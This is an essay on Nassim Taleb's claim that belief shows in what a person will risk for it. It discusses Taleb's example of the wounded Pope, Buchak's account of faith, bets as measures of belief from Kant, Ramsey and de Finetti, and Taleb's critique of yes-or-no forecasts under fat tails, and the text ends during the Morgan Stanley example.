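# Taleb's "soul in the game": judging belief by the risk a person will bear for it

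## What Taleb claims about belief and risk

Nassim Nicholas Taleb writes about probability and traded derivatives for twenty-one years before he turned to research. His books deal mostly with rare, extreme events and the people who profit from ignoring them. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that people show what they believe by what they are willing to lose if they are wrong, and that stated opinion alone shows little. "If you do not take risks for your opinion, you are nothing," he writes. He applies the idea to economists, politicians and popes.

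The claim sounds like common sense partly because it conflates sincerity, confidence and truth. Someone who risks money or life on a belief is probably sincere, but inferring how confident they are from the size of the risk takes more argument. A large stake may have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

### Skin in the game and soul in the game

People have skin in the game when they bear a share of the harm if their own decision, advice or forecast turns out badly. In finance the phrase often means only a share of the profits, a usage Taleb explicitly rejects. Moros, in notes on *Skin in the Game*, quotes him as asking for "a share of the harm" and a penalty when something goes wrong. A fund manager who collects a bonus in good years and pays nothing back in bad ones has an incentive but no skin in the game.

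Taleb and Sandis gave the fullest statement of the rule before the book, in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013). They start from Hammurabi's code, the Babylonian law of about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They argue that the builder knows more about the house than any inspector can, and that the foundation is the best place to hide a shortcut, so the threat of death deters shortcuts that an inspector could miss.

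Taleb and the philosopher Sandis apply a similar rule to forecasters, whose errors rarely hurt them. People take more risk once they have seen a number, so a bad forecast does damage. Taleb and Sandis tell the listener to disregard the forecaster's opinion and ask what the forecaster holds in a portfolio or is committed to doing. If an economist predicts a crash but keeps all her savings in shares, the listener should go by the shares. They do not apply the rule strictly. A lost reputation can serve as the penalty where mistakes are visible, as with surgeons, and the maker of a cancer drug need not take it unless ill.

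Taleb and Sandis want the rule to deter people who are dishonest and to remove people who are wrong, even if they are honest. Deterrence works at once, because people who know that they will share a loss have a reason not to push it onto somebody else. Removal takes longer. A bad driver eventually crashes and stops endangering people, and an unskilled forecaster who trades on his own forecasts eventually goes broke and stops giving advice.

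Only the removal of people who lose has much to do with truth, and it takes time. When someone has staked something on just one forecast, nobody has been removed yet. Where losses are rare and enormous, removal can take a very long time, because a bad strategy may earn steady money for years first. Taleb's mathematics of payoffs is largely about this problem. Having a stake also does not make people modest. Taleb and Sandis cite work by the economists Malmendier and Tate on chief executives who, out of overconfidence, put too much of their own money into their own companies. Those executives had plenty of skin in the game and took more risk because of it. Taleb and Sandis therefore call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

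Taleb reserves the phrase "soul in the game" for commitment that goes beyond self-interest. His standard example is artisans. In the passages Moros quotes, they work for existential reasons first and for money later, refuse to sell defective work because it would hurt their pride, and have taboos they would not break for any profit. *Skin in the Review*, a largely hostile review of the book in Law & Liberty, highlights Taleb's example of a shoemaker in Westchester County who just wants to go on being a shoemaker.

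The phrase also fits people who take risks for others. Taleb and Sandis call it altruism when someone has skin in another person's game, and selfishness when someone keeps the gains and passes on the risk. They count bearing one's own risk as neither. Taleb said in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on Self-Education and Doing the Math* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, that nobody should rise in society without taking risks for others.

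This idea is much broader than the principle about belief. The shoemaker need not hold any disputed opinion, and a firefighter can run into a building while thinking it will probably collapse. Like Taleb's true believer, both give something up, and an onlooker can see from what they give up what they care about.

### The Pope goes to hospital

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Taleb credits it to the economist Paul Samuelson, "or possibly the Semitic gods". If a shopper buys pears when apples cost the same, the economist concludes, without asking, that the shopper prefers pears. In *Is the Pope Atheist?*, a draft chapter for the book, Taleb (2015) applies the method to risks instead of purchases, arguing that opinions mean little unless people take risks for them.

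Taleb's test case is the shooting of Pope John Paul II in 1981. The ambulance took the Pope to the Gemelli clinic in Rome, which had some of the best doctors in Italy. Taleb observes that the drivers never considered stopping at a chapel first to give God "first right of refusal" on the treatment. Nobody in the Vatican seems to have felt any conflict about putting the doctors first, though Catholics prayed for the Pope and many believed afterwards that God had answered.

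Taleb then imagines an atheist leader of equal rank who reaches the same hospital at the same time with the same wounds. His well-wishers dress less colourfully and offer "hope" where the Catholics offered prayers, but the emergency otherwise runs almost identically. So when the most is at stake, an onlooker cannot tell the two creeds apart by what people do. Taleb, who is Greek Orthodox, thinks that most Christians, himself included, make their central medical and ethical decisions as atheists do.

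From this he distinguishes, in the draft, between "beliefs that are decorative" and "those that map to action". A decorative belief is one that a person professes but that doesn't change any decision where something is at stake. The two kinds look the same in words and can be told apart only when the believer could lose something by being wrong. Taleb therefore holds, in a sentence Moros quotes from the 2018 book, that the strength of a belief can show itself "only through what you are willing to risk for it".

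Eliason's highlights from *Skin in the Game* also include the ambulance example and a classification that Taleb builds on it. Taleb calls most Orthodox and Catholic Christians "atheists in actions, religious in words", and Salafi Islamists and suicide bombers religious in both. He says he knows of nobody who is an atheist in both, since even atheists keep some rituals, superstitions and respect for the dead.

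### What an onlooker can learn from the ambulance

A believing Pope would have gone to hospital too, which is a problem for the example. Taleb concedes in the draft that trying the chapel first would have gone against Catholic teaching, because the Church would regard it as voluntary death, which it bans. A believing Pope therefore has a religious reason to see a doctor as well as the usual one.

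Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the consequence exact. Let $B$ stand for "the Pope believes", $A$ for "the Pope is privately an atheist" and $H$ for "he goes to hospital first". Then

$$\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(A\mid H)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(H\mid B)}{P(H\mid A)}$$

Believers and atheists with bullet wounds both nearly always go to hospital, so the last fraction is about 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The Pope's trip to hospital therefore shouldn't change what an onlooker thinks about his faith.

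Celibacy is a better test. Taleb mentions it, along with the hours of prayer, but sets both aside because they are not matters of life and death. But on his own account a stake is something a person could lose if he is wrong, and a man who gives up marriage and children for a God who does not exist has lost a great deal. If, to invent some numbers, one sincere believer in ten and one atheist in five hundred would accept such a life, the last fraction is 50. The onlooker has then learned a lot, and by this measure the Pope's belief is far from decorative.

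Taleb also mentions Christian Scientists, who do behave differently from atheists when they fall ill. But their doctrine about medicine differs from the Pope's, so it would be odd to conclude that they believe in God more firmly than he does.

The general point is an old one in philosophy, where Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm pressed it against behaviourism in the 1950s: no belief leads to an action by itself. It does so only together with what the person wants and what else the person believes. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or may not mind getting wet. Revealed preference gets around this in the fruit shop because the shopper knows what a pear is, so the economist can take the beliefs for granted and solve for the wants. Taleb runs the method the other way, from actions to beliefs, and for that he has to take the wants for granted, along with all the other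 beliefs. (A bet tries to fix the wants by making them a sum of money, which is why people reach for bets as a measure of confidence.)

If the aim is to predict behavior, Taleb is still right that the creed doesn't matter in an emergency, since knowing that a leader is Catholic doesn't help predict where the ambulance will go. He also writes that he is *defining* atheism "in deeds", by how far a person's actions differ from an atheist's. A definition can't be mistaken, but under this one "the Pope is an atheist" is no longer a claim about what the Pope thinks.

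### What decorative beliefs are for

Taleb thinks decorative beliefs can still be useful. In the draft he calls much of belief "background furniture for the human mind", suggests that it may work as therapy, and ends by asking what all the strange rules outside the hospital are for. Read and Taleb had already offered an answer in *Religion, Heuristics, and Intergenerational Risk Management* (2014). The ancient words we translate as "believe" were closer to "trust", which is why the Latin *credere* also gave us "credit". Religious belief in this older sense is a willingness to act and, above all, a set of prohibitions on acting.

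Read and Taleb's main example is debt. Every Abrahamic tradition except Protestantism has had some ban on lending at interest. Few people will follow an argument about how borrowing magnifies forecasting errors, but people can understand that God forbids something. A community that obeys is less likely to be ruined by a kind of crisis that nobody alive remembers. Read and Taleb therefore judge such a belief by its consequences, and ultimately by whether the populations that held it survived. They acknowledge that an idea that describes the world badly can last because of its side benefits. Taleb writes more bluntly in *Skin in the Game* (2018) that only actions can be rational, not beliefs in themselves, and that survival comes before truth.

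This answer defends the beliefs by treating them as less decorative. When people obey a ban on interest, it changes decisions with a lot of money at stake, so it doesn't fit the definition of decorative. The answer suggests that the effects of religion show up in how people borrow, eat and marry over a lifetime, and that emergencies are a poor place to look for them.

The answer has little evidence behind it. Read and Taleb don't compare populations with and without the ban, and they present the idea as a provocation that needs more research. Protestants have survived, though by Read and Taleb's account they lack the ban. The Law & Liberty reviewer's objection is harder to answer. Taleb writes that belief is literal in science, while in real life it is "an instrument to do things". The reviewer argues that if this statement is not itself science, then by its own standard it is an instrument,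 and nobody needs to take it as literally true. The reviewer adds that the Orthodox, as their name suggests, think they have *right* beliefs.

### Sacrifice as evidence of commitment

Elsewhere in the book Taleb gives sacrifice much more weight than he gives the Pope's celibacy. In a passage among Eliason's highlights, he writes that belief without sacrifice is historically new, and that a creed's strength once came from its worshippers' skin in the game rather than from proofs of its gods' powers. This is close to what biologists and economists call a costly signal, an act that shows others something about a person because anyone of whom it wasn't true would lose too much by doing it. For example, someone who thinks God commands a weekly day without work can reasonably accept the lost work, but someone who joined the religion only to borrow tools from neighbours gets nothing in return for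 it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied the idea to learning in a 2009 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior*. People pick up most of their beliefs from others, who can lie. Learners can protect themselves by watching for what Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would seem harmful or burdensome to the speaker if the speaker did not hold the professed belief. A simple example is eating a mushroom you have just called safe. Henrich included this habit in a mathematical model of cultural evolution and found conditions under which a belief and a practice that requires sacrifice sustain each other. The next generation adopts the belief because it sees people keep up the practice, and then keeps up the practice because it holds the belief. The model shows that this mechanism could work, but not how often it does. Nothing in the model favours true beliefs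 over false ones, except where a false belief promptly harms the person displaying it, as with the mushroom.

In a 2003 study, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler collected historical records on 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. They counted the demands each commune made on its members in 22 categories, including food taboos, limits on possessions, rules about marriage and sex, and restrictions on contact with outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Among the religious communes, those that made more demands lasted longer, even after Sosis and Bressler controlled for population, income and founding date.

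Among the secular communes, the number of demands made no difference to how long they lasted. Simple signalling does not easily explain this, because having to give up meat or private property should put off half-hearted people in a secular commune too. Apparently the demands work only in combination with something else that the religious communes had. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a commune of devoted people can impose stricter rules. Still, the study fits the view that sacrifice goes with commitment to a group. A commune's lifespan measures how well its members cooperated, which they could do even if their theology was mistaken.

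Sacrifice can also produce belief instead of revealing it. Taleb dismisses Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because there is so much to win and so little to lose, as religion without skin in the game. The Law & Liberty reviewer replies that Taleb has Pascal backwards. Pascal advises people who cannot believe to imitate those who "now stake all their possessions", to take holy water and have masses said, and to let belief follow. An onlooker who inferred firm faith from such a person's first few months at mass would be wrong.

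### Faith as a risky commitment

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Faith and Traditions*, gives a more exact version of the link between conviction and risk. On her account, a person can have faith in a claim only if they care whether it is true, have a positive attitude towards it, and have evidence that doesn't settle it. Faith then means being willing to commit to risks on the claim without first looking for more evidence, and to follow through when evidence against it comes in. A person has stronger faith if they would perform riskier acts and follow through despite stronger contrary evidence.

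Her example is a friend who has promised to pick you up at the airport. If you have faith that she will come, you don't ring to remind her, and you don't call a cab when you can't find her, so you will be worse off if she lets you down.

So far this sounds like Taleb, but Buchak makes distinctions that he doesn't. Not all risk-taking is faith, because someone may take a risk only after checking everything, or may abandon it at the first bad sign. Faith also differs from credence, the degree of confidence that a person's evidence supports. A graduate student who fails an exam may think she is less likely to finish than before, and stay in the programme anyway. Her stake is unchanged but her confidence has fallen, so anyone who judged her confidence by her stake would be wrong, though they would be right that she is committed. The positive attitude matters too. A householder who spends his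 savings on flood defences has risked money on the belief that a flood is coming, but it would be strange to say that he has faith in the flood.

Buchak's account also explains what is wrong with the ambulance example. Calling a doctor would be a hedge that reveals a lack of faith, like calling the cab, only if the Pope had faith that God would heal him without doctors. Catholicism does not promise that. Faith that God exists, or that God is good, exposes a believer to other risks, and those are the ones to examine. We can't judge how strongly the Pope believes until we specify which claim we mean and which acts would go badly if it were false.

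Even on this account, risk is evidence of commitment, not of truth. Taleb counts suicide bombers as religious in both word and action, and by his principle nobody could show more belief. Christian martyrs have died for a creed that contradicts theirs. There is no good reason to doubt the sincerity of either group, and at least one of the two creeds is false. Nietzsche, whom Taleb likes to quote, scathingly rejected the idea that a martyr's death supports the martyr's cause in *The Antichrist*.

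A person's death for a claim can still make fraud unlikely. If a woman says she saw soldiers burn a village and dies rather than retract it, she probably wasn't lying, though she could have been mistaken. How much her honesty supports the claim depends on how well she could see what happened, and she was standing in the village. A man who dies for a doctrine about the nature of God may be just as honest, but he was in no better position to know whether it was true than the people who killed him.

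## How a bet measures belief, and what distorts the measurement

Unlike martyrdom or a life of celibacy, a bet comes with odds, which anyone can convert into a percentage.

Immanuel Kant described betting as a test of conviction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In his example, a man states his opinions with total confidence until somebody offers him a wager. Sometimes the man turns out to be "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten", and at ten he notices for the first time that he might be wrong. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, points out that although refusing the bet proves that the conviction was missing, accepting it doesn't prove that the conviction was there. Kant also wrote that he might bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if there were a way to find out.

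### From odds to a percentage

Kant varied the size of the stake, while Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, looked at the odds. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he thought the old method of measuring belief by finding the lowest odds a person will accept was fundamentally sound. He also thought people bet far more often than they realise, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

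Suppose someone risks an amount $a$ to win an amount $b$ on a claim to which she gives probability $p$. Her average gain is $pb-(1-p)a$, which comes to zero when

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A bet's implied probability is the confidence at which it breaks even. If someone risks $30 to win $10, that is 30/40, or 75%. At 80% confidence she expects to gain $2, and at 70% she expects to lose $2. So if money is all she cares about, she is at least 75% sure if she accepts and at most 75% sure if she declines. To get a more exact figure, the questioner has to keep changing the odds until she switches her answer. The economist Bryan Caplan once gave Walter Block odds of 200 to 1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president, and claimed his $1 on Econlib (2009), an economics site. Caplan's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who is at least 99.5% sure.

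The formula also gives 75% for risking $3 to win $1 and for risking $3,000 to win $1,000. The size of the stake mainly determines how much money a careless answer costs. Suppose she accepts on a hunch but would have said 60% after ten minutes' thought. The hunch costs her an average of 60 cents on the smaller bet and $600 on the larger one, so the larger bet is well worth ten minutes' thought. Kant's man may have reconsidered at the tenth ducat for a similar reason, or he may have been unable to afford to lose ten.

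The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently of Ramsey, went further in the 1930s and defined probability as a betting price. A person names the price at which she would trade a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and somebody else decides whether she buys or sells. If she says $90 when she is only 60% sure, the other person can sell her a ticket for $90 that she thinks is worth $60. De Finetti also showed that prices which break the rules of probability expose her to a guaranteed loss. If she pays $60 for a ticket on rain and $60 for a ticket on no rain, she spends $120 and collects $100 whether or not it rains. Her prices can follow the rules and still be badly wrong, as they would be if she were 99% sure of rain every morning in the Sahara.

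### Nate Silver's offer and the blind bet

Shortly before the US presidential election of 2012, the television host Joe Scarborough wrote that anyone who thought the race was "anything but a toss-up" was an ideologue and a joke. Nate Silver, who ran a forecasting blog at the New York Times, thought Barack Obama was the favorite. On 2 November, his model gave Obama an 80.9% chance of winning (Rieder, 2012, *Score This One for Nate Silver*). Silver proposed a bet on Twitter in which Scarborough would give $1,000 to the Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would do so if Mitt Romney won. He later raised the sum to $2,000.

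The bet was a rather crude measurement. An even bet shows only that the person offering it is more than 50% sure. To back up 80.9%, Silver would have had to risk more than $4,200 against Scarborough's $1,000. Since the money went to charity either way, neither man could win any for himself.

Margaret Sullivan, the paper's public editor, objected for a different reason. She called the offer inappropriate for a Times journalist and thought it helped critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to sway the outcome. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that Silver didn't need to back Obama, because he should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied. Tabarrok proposed that the Times bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose the side at random, and wait until after the election to tell him which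 side he had. The bet would then give Silver no reason to hope for either candidate, and Tabarrok thought it would still motivate him to forecast accurately.

Choosing the side at random gives Silver less reason to be accurate than Tabarrok suggests, though Tabarrok is right about the hoping. Suppose Silver privately gives Obama a 75% chance of winning, and the two sides put up a total of $1,000 in proportion to the forecast he publishes. If he publishes 75%, the bet is fair to both sides. If he publishes 90%, the Obama side risks $900 to win $100 and loses $150 on average, while the Romney side gains $150 on average. A coin toss gives him each side half the time, so his average gain is zero whatever number he publishes.

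An honest forecast does make his winnings and losses less variable. If $q$ is his real probability and $p$ the published one, the variance for a pot of size 1 is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has some reason to be honest. But it is a weak one, since going from 75% to 90% raises the typical swing only from $433 to $458. Tabarrok doesn't specify the size of the bet, and if the paper always risked the same $1,000 of salary, exaggeration would actually pay. Publishing 90% would earn Silver $667 on average, because half the time the coin would give him 9-to-1 odds on a Romney win that he thinks has one chance in four.

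De Finetti's version fixes this by letting an opponent choose which side of the bet to take. If Silver publishes 90%, a critic who believes 75% takes the Romney side of the $1,000 pot and leaves Silver with the average loss of $150. Silver's willingness to let a well-informed critic pick the side is therefore much better evidence of honesty than his willingness to let a coin toss decide it.

Obama won, which by itself was only weak evidence for Silver's model. The probability of that result was 80.9% under the model and 50% under the toss-up view. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then have been about 62% confident in Silver's model.

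### Betting as a norm

Caplan treats this sort of betting as a test of intellectual honesty. As a young man he thought only fools bet. Then he met the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper "Could Gambling Save Science?" had proposed betting markets on scientific questions. By 2016 he had concluded, in a post on Econlib, that "people who don't bet are knaves". He proposes a Bettors' Oath, a promise to bet on any public statement one makes or retract it.

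A similar norm is common in the rationalist community, a loose movement around the forum LessWrong whose members try to state their beliefs as probabilities. The pressure to bet can get a bit rough. In *Nate Silver Will Tax Your Crap*, a blogger at Discover admitted to nearly harassing commenters who doubted the 2012 polls but wouldn't bet. When someone asked on Twitter why people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013).

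Caplan gives more weight to a betting record than to a single bet. On Econlib (2017), he compares a single win to a single tennis match and a betting record to a ranking. His own record was then 14 wins out of 14, which would have had a 1 in 16,384 chance if each bet had been a coin toss. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, warned doubters against being too clever to see that the record meant something important.

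Caplan's perfect record on 14 bets was easier to achieve than calling 14 coin tosses correctly, because he mostly bets that nothing dramatic will happen. If each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, anyone who made the same bets would have had a 49% chance of winning them all. He would still deserve credit for finding people who offered even odds, which shows that he judged better than they did, though not necessarily better than everybody else. Commenters under *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, note that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. Profit would be a better score than the number of wins. For example, a person who makes ten bets, each risking $10 to win $90, and wins only three is $200 ahead.

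Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger and Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, rejects the norm of betting on one's views. In *Must you bet your views?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), he calls it a tax on ideas and says that people's investment portfolios are "their real bets". Taleb and Sandis likewise advise listeners to ask what investments a forecaster holds. Caplan (2009) replies that a bet can isolate one question, while a portfolio bundles many together. Someone who owns an index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the price of risk, but only so far as they affect shares.

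Cowen asked why people with such foresight don't run successful hedge funds. Caplan answered on Econlib (2021) with the example of someone who forecasts that unemployment will fall to 4%. Share prices may already reflect that fall, so the forecaster has no reason to buy shares, but she can still profit by betting against a friend who disagrees about unemployment. This seems right to me as far as belief goes.

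 If the market already expects 4%, though, her win shows only that she knew something her friend had missed.

Cowen's stronger argument, from a July 2013 post, is that a personal bet is too small to matter to anyone's finances, so people make it for pride, much as they support a sports team. To find out what people really think, he would look at whom they married and how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that the world has far more possible futures than assets, so portfolios can reveal only a few coarse beliefs. Cowen's own habits support Tabarrok's point. He says he buys and holds a diversified portfolio while changing his mind on many economic issues, so nobody could learn his current views from it.

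### Why people refuse good bets and take bad ones

Ramsey had already noticed that money bets are an inexact measure of belief, partly because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has many. Suppose a woman with $1,000 is 60% sure of something and is offered an even bet of $500 on it. On average she would gain $100. But if money matters to her in proportion to what she already has (economists call this logarithmic utility), losing $500 would hurt more than gaining $500 would help, and she should refuse unless she is at least 63% sure. Someone with $100,000 and the same 60% confidence should accept. Anyone judging their confidence by these choices would wrongly conclude that the richer person was more confident.

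Ramsey proposed first measuring what the money is worth to the person. If she is indifferent between a certain $400 and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing, then $400 is halfway in value between nothing and $1,000 for her. Repeating the question gives a scale on which to restate the odds. De Finetti preferred small stakes. At $5 instead of $500, the woman with $1,000 should accept too. But small stakes bring back Cowen's problem, because people with plenty of money may ignore them. One Econlib writer nearly always agreed with Caplan's side but still didn't want such bets because they weren't worth the aggravation.

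An offer to bet can also be evidence that one's belief is wrong. Suppose a man is 60% sure of a claim and a stranger offers him an even bet against it. He thinks half of such strangers know the answer and offer only when he is wrong, while the other half know nothing and always offer. The offer is then twice as likely if he is wrong, so his confidence should fall from 60% to 43%. He should refuse the bet, even though his original belief was sincere. A commenter on Caplan's 2021 post learned this as a teenager by losing three or four bets to a brother, each on something that had seemed 100% certain.

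The wording of a bet can also distort the measurement. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large member state would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't leave until 31 January 2020, so he won by a month, and anyone who had foreseen Brexit and bet on it lost. Economists also argued about the terms when Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman in 2009 to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast. Barkley Rosser, commenting under Caplan's reply to Cowen, objected that Krugman could think the stimulus would work and still expect growth to fall short of the forecast. Even a small doubt about the wording can be reason to refuse a bet. A person who is 90% sure of an event, but sees a 20% chance of losing the win over the wording, has only a 72% chance of collecting. She should refuse to risk $30 to win $10, because she would need a 75% chance to break even.

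Doubts about payment have the same effect. If she expects her opponent to pay up only half the time, the $10 prize is worth $5 to her, and she needs to be 86% sure instead of 75%.

All of these make people look less confident than they are, but publicity can make them look more confident. A pundit who gives a claim only a 20% chance loses $60 on average by betting $100 on it at even odds, and may accept that loss for the attention. The economist Noah Smith, in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), used his own betting as a counterexample to Caplan. He had made bets with two people, each of whom thought he was an idiot, that he couldn't lose when taken together. For example, someone could risk $50 to win $100 from one friend if a candidate wins, and $50 to win $100 from another if the candidate loses. The bettor makes $50 either way without needing any opinion about the candidate.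 Tabarrok concedes the example but thinks it unusual, since most personal bets have no matching bet on the other side.

So Merle's reading of Kant overstates what the betting test can prove. People also refuse bets for reasons unrelated to doubt, and a refusal proves a lack of conviction only when those reasons are absent.

De Finetti defined degrees of belief as betting prices, so on his definition these distortions can't be measurement errors, because there is no separate belief for the price to get wrong. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek attacked definitions of this kind in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He thinks some things more likely than others, but no bet attracts him because he doesn't care about winning. If such a monk is possible, degrees of belief are not dispositions to bet. Someone could reply that a creature without preferences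 is too strange to settle the matter. The stranger with inside knowledge is a more ordinary case, and *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* generalises it by arguing that a person's confidence in a claim can differ from the confidence she would have if she were offered a bet on it and took it. Betting can still be a useful way to measure belief even if it doesn't define it.

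### What happens when researchers pay for accuracy

Political surveys are a good place to test whether money changes what people say, because American Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether people believe those answers or are just cheering for their party. In the first experiment, one group answered as usual, while each correct answer improved the other group's chances of winning a gift card in a raffle. The gap between the parties shrank by about 55%. In the second experiment, payment for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

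The "don't know" result shows that many people who had given the party's answer were aware that they didn't know, rather than secretly believing the opposite. It also shows a weakness of ordinary bets, which don't reward people for admitting ignorance.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two nationally representative surveys on economic conditions. Paying respondents for accurate answers and simply asking for them on screen each significantly reduced the differences between the parties' answers, so a request alone can remove at least some of the insincerity.

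Later work found less pretence. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reported in 2021 that large partisan gaps remained even when they paid people for correct answers and let them look up information first. People tended to choose sources that suited their party, and apparently believed what they read. Payment can't correct such sincere mistakes, though it can remove pretence.

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody can look up the answer. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. One market used real money, and the other used play money, with prizes and bragging rights for the best traders. The two were about equally accurate over 208 American football games, and the favourites in each won roughly two thirds of the time. But football fans may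 care enough about being right even with no money at stake. In 2006, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz looked beyond sport and found that the real-money market did significantly better.

A payment scheme can also introduce errors. Economists often use a rule that gives people a better chance of a prize the more accurate their report is. In theory, an honest report gives everyone the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk, which deals with the problem of the woman with $1,000. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this rule in 2022 by telling people the true probability of an event and asking them to report it. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and the errors tended towards 50%. People seem to have misread the payment table and hedged. They were most truthful when the researchers left out the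 figures and told them only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning.

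## Why Taleb distrusts yes-or-no bets

Even if a yes-or-no bet perfectly measured how likely someone thinks an event is, it would not show how large they expect the event to be. Taleb thinks the size usually matters more than the probability.

In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), Taleb describes a meeting at a New York investment house where someone asked for his view of the stock market. He said there was about a 70% chance that it would go up slightly over the next week. A colleague objected that he had just boasted of a large short position in S&P 500 futures, which would make money only if the market fell. Jon's (2012) review of the book on the investing site Dr Wealth quotes his answer, "I did not change my mind!" Taleb thought the market was more likely to rise, but that a fall could be large.

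To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose he saw a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall. The expected change is

$$0.7\times 1\%-0.3\times 10\%=-2.3\%$$

The short position therefore gains 2.3% on average, although it loses money in seven weeks out of ten.

"Bet on it" and "show me your portfolio" are different demands, and this trader would honestly give opposite answers to them. He would take an even bet that the market will rise, but his portfolio would show a position that profits from a fall. A listener would also learn very little from the portfolio about how likely he thinks a rise is. With moves of these sizes, selling makes money on average whenever the chance of a rise is below 10/11, so a listener who knew the sizes could conclude only that he puts the chance below about 91%.

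### How much a threshold leaves out

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), Taleb retells the story with an angry manager and works out the mathematics. A binary bet pays one fixed sum if an event happens and another if it doesn't. An exposure is what a person gains or loses at each possible size of an outcome. Taleb accepts de Finetti's view that a belief about a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a price for a bet, but he objects when researchers use such bets as stand-ins for exposures.

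Let $X$ be a loss, $f$ its probability density, and $K$ the threshold at which people start calling the loss a disaster. The expected loss beyond the threshold is

$$I_1=\int_K^\infty x f(x)\,dx$$

which counts every loss above $K$ at its full size, weighted by its probability. The cruder product of threshold and probability is

$$I_2=K\,P(X>K)$$

which treats every disaster as if it stopped exactly at $K$. This is also the average payout of a binary bet that pays $K$ when the loss passes $K$. The ratio $I_1/I_2$ is the average size of the losses that pass the threshold, divided by the threshold.

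Under thin tails, extremes become rare so quickly that a loss above a high threshold is usually only slightly above it. For the bell curve, Taleb calculates that the average loss above the threshold is 1.36 times the threshold when one loss in ten exceeds it, and 1.06 times when one in 10,000 does. This ratio tends to 1 as the threshold rises, so multiplying a high threshold by the probability of exceeding it gives a good estimate of the expected loss from such events.

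Fat tails are different. Under a power law, $P(X>x)=(L/x)^\alpha$ for large losses, where $L$ is a constant and $\alpha$ measures how fast extremes become rare. Doubling the size of the loss always divides its probability by $2^\alpha$, however large the loss already is. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss into two parts:

$$I_1=K\,P(X>K)+\int_K^\infty P(X>x)\,dx$$

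The first part is $I_2$. For a power law with $\alpha$ above 1, the second part comes to $I_2/(\alpha-1)$, so

$$\frac{I_1}{I_2}=1+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

Raising the threshold doesn't bring this ratio closer to 1. The ratio is 1.5 at $\alpha=3$ and about 7 at $\alpha=1.16$, which corresponds to the "80/20" pattern Pareto found in Italian landholding.

Now suppose a forecaster predicts a "collapse", by which she means bank losses above $1 billion, and $\alpha$ is 1.16. Losses above $1 billion average $7.25 billion. If she raises the threshold to $10 billion, the average rises to $72.5 billion. Because there is no typical collapse, Taleb thinks nobody can know how large a yes-or-no contract to buy as protection against one. The average is also a poor guide to any single loss. Half of the losses above $1 billion stay below $1.82 billion, and about one in ten exceeds the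 $7.25 billion average. She could predict several collapses correctly and still give her listeners little idea of how much damage to prepare for.

The probability of an event and the expected payoff from it can even move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a skewed distribution (a lognormal) with a fixed mean. Suppose a start-up's value follows this distribution and averages $1 million. If the uncertainty parameter rises from 1 to 2, the chance that the start-up is worth more than $1 million falls from 31% to 16%, but the contribution of those good outcomes to the average rises from about $690,000 to $840,000. A yes-or-no bet on "success" therefore becomes less attractive, even though an investor who profits only from the good outcomes can expect to make more.

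### Right about the crisis and still losing money

In Taleb's main cautionary tale, Morgan Stanley decided in 2007 to protect itself against a housing "collapse", before the market had started to decline. The market then declined, and the firm lost $10 billion on the protection.

In the working paper *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb explains the position in terms of puts, which are contracts that pay the amount by which a price ends up below a set level. The firm in effect bought puts at one level and sold a larger number at lower levels. Suppose an index of house prices stands at 100, and a firm buys one put at 100 and sells two at 80. Ignoring what the contracts cost, the firm gains 20 if the index falls to 80. It breaks even at 60 and loses one point for every point the index falls below that.

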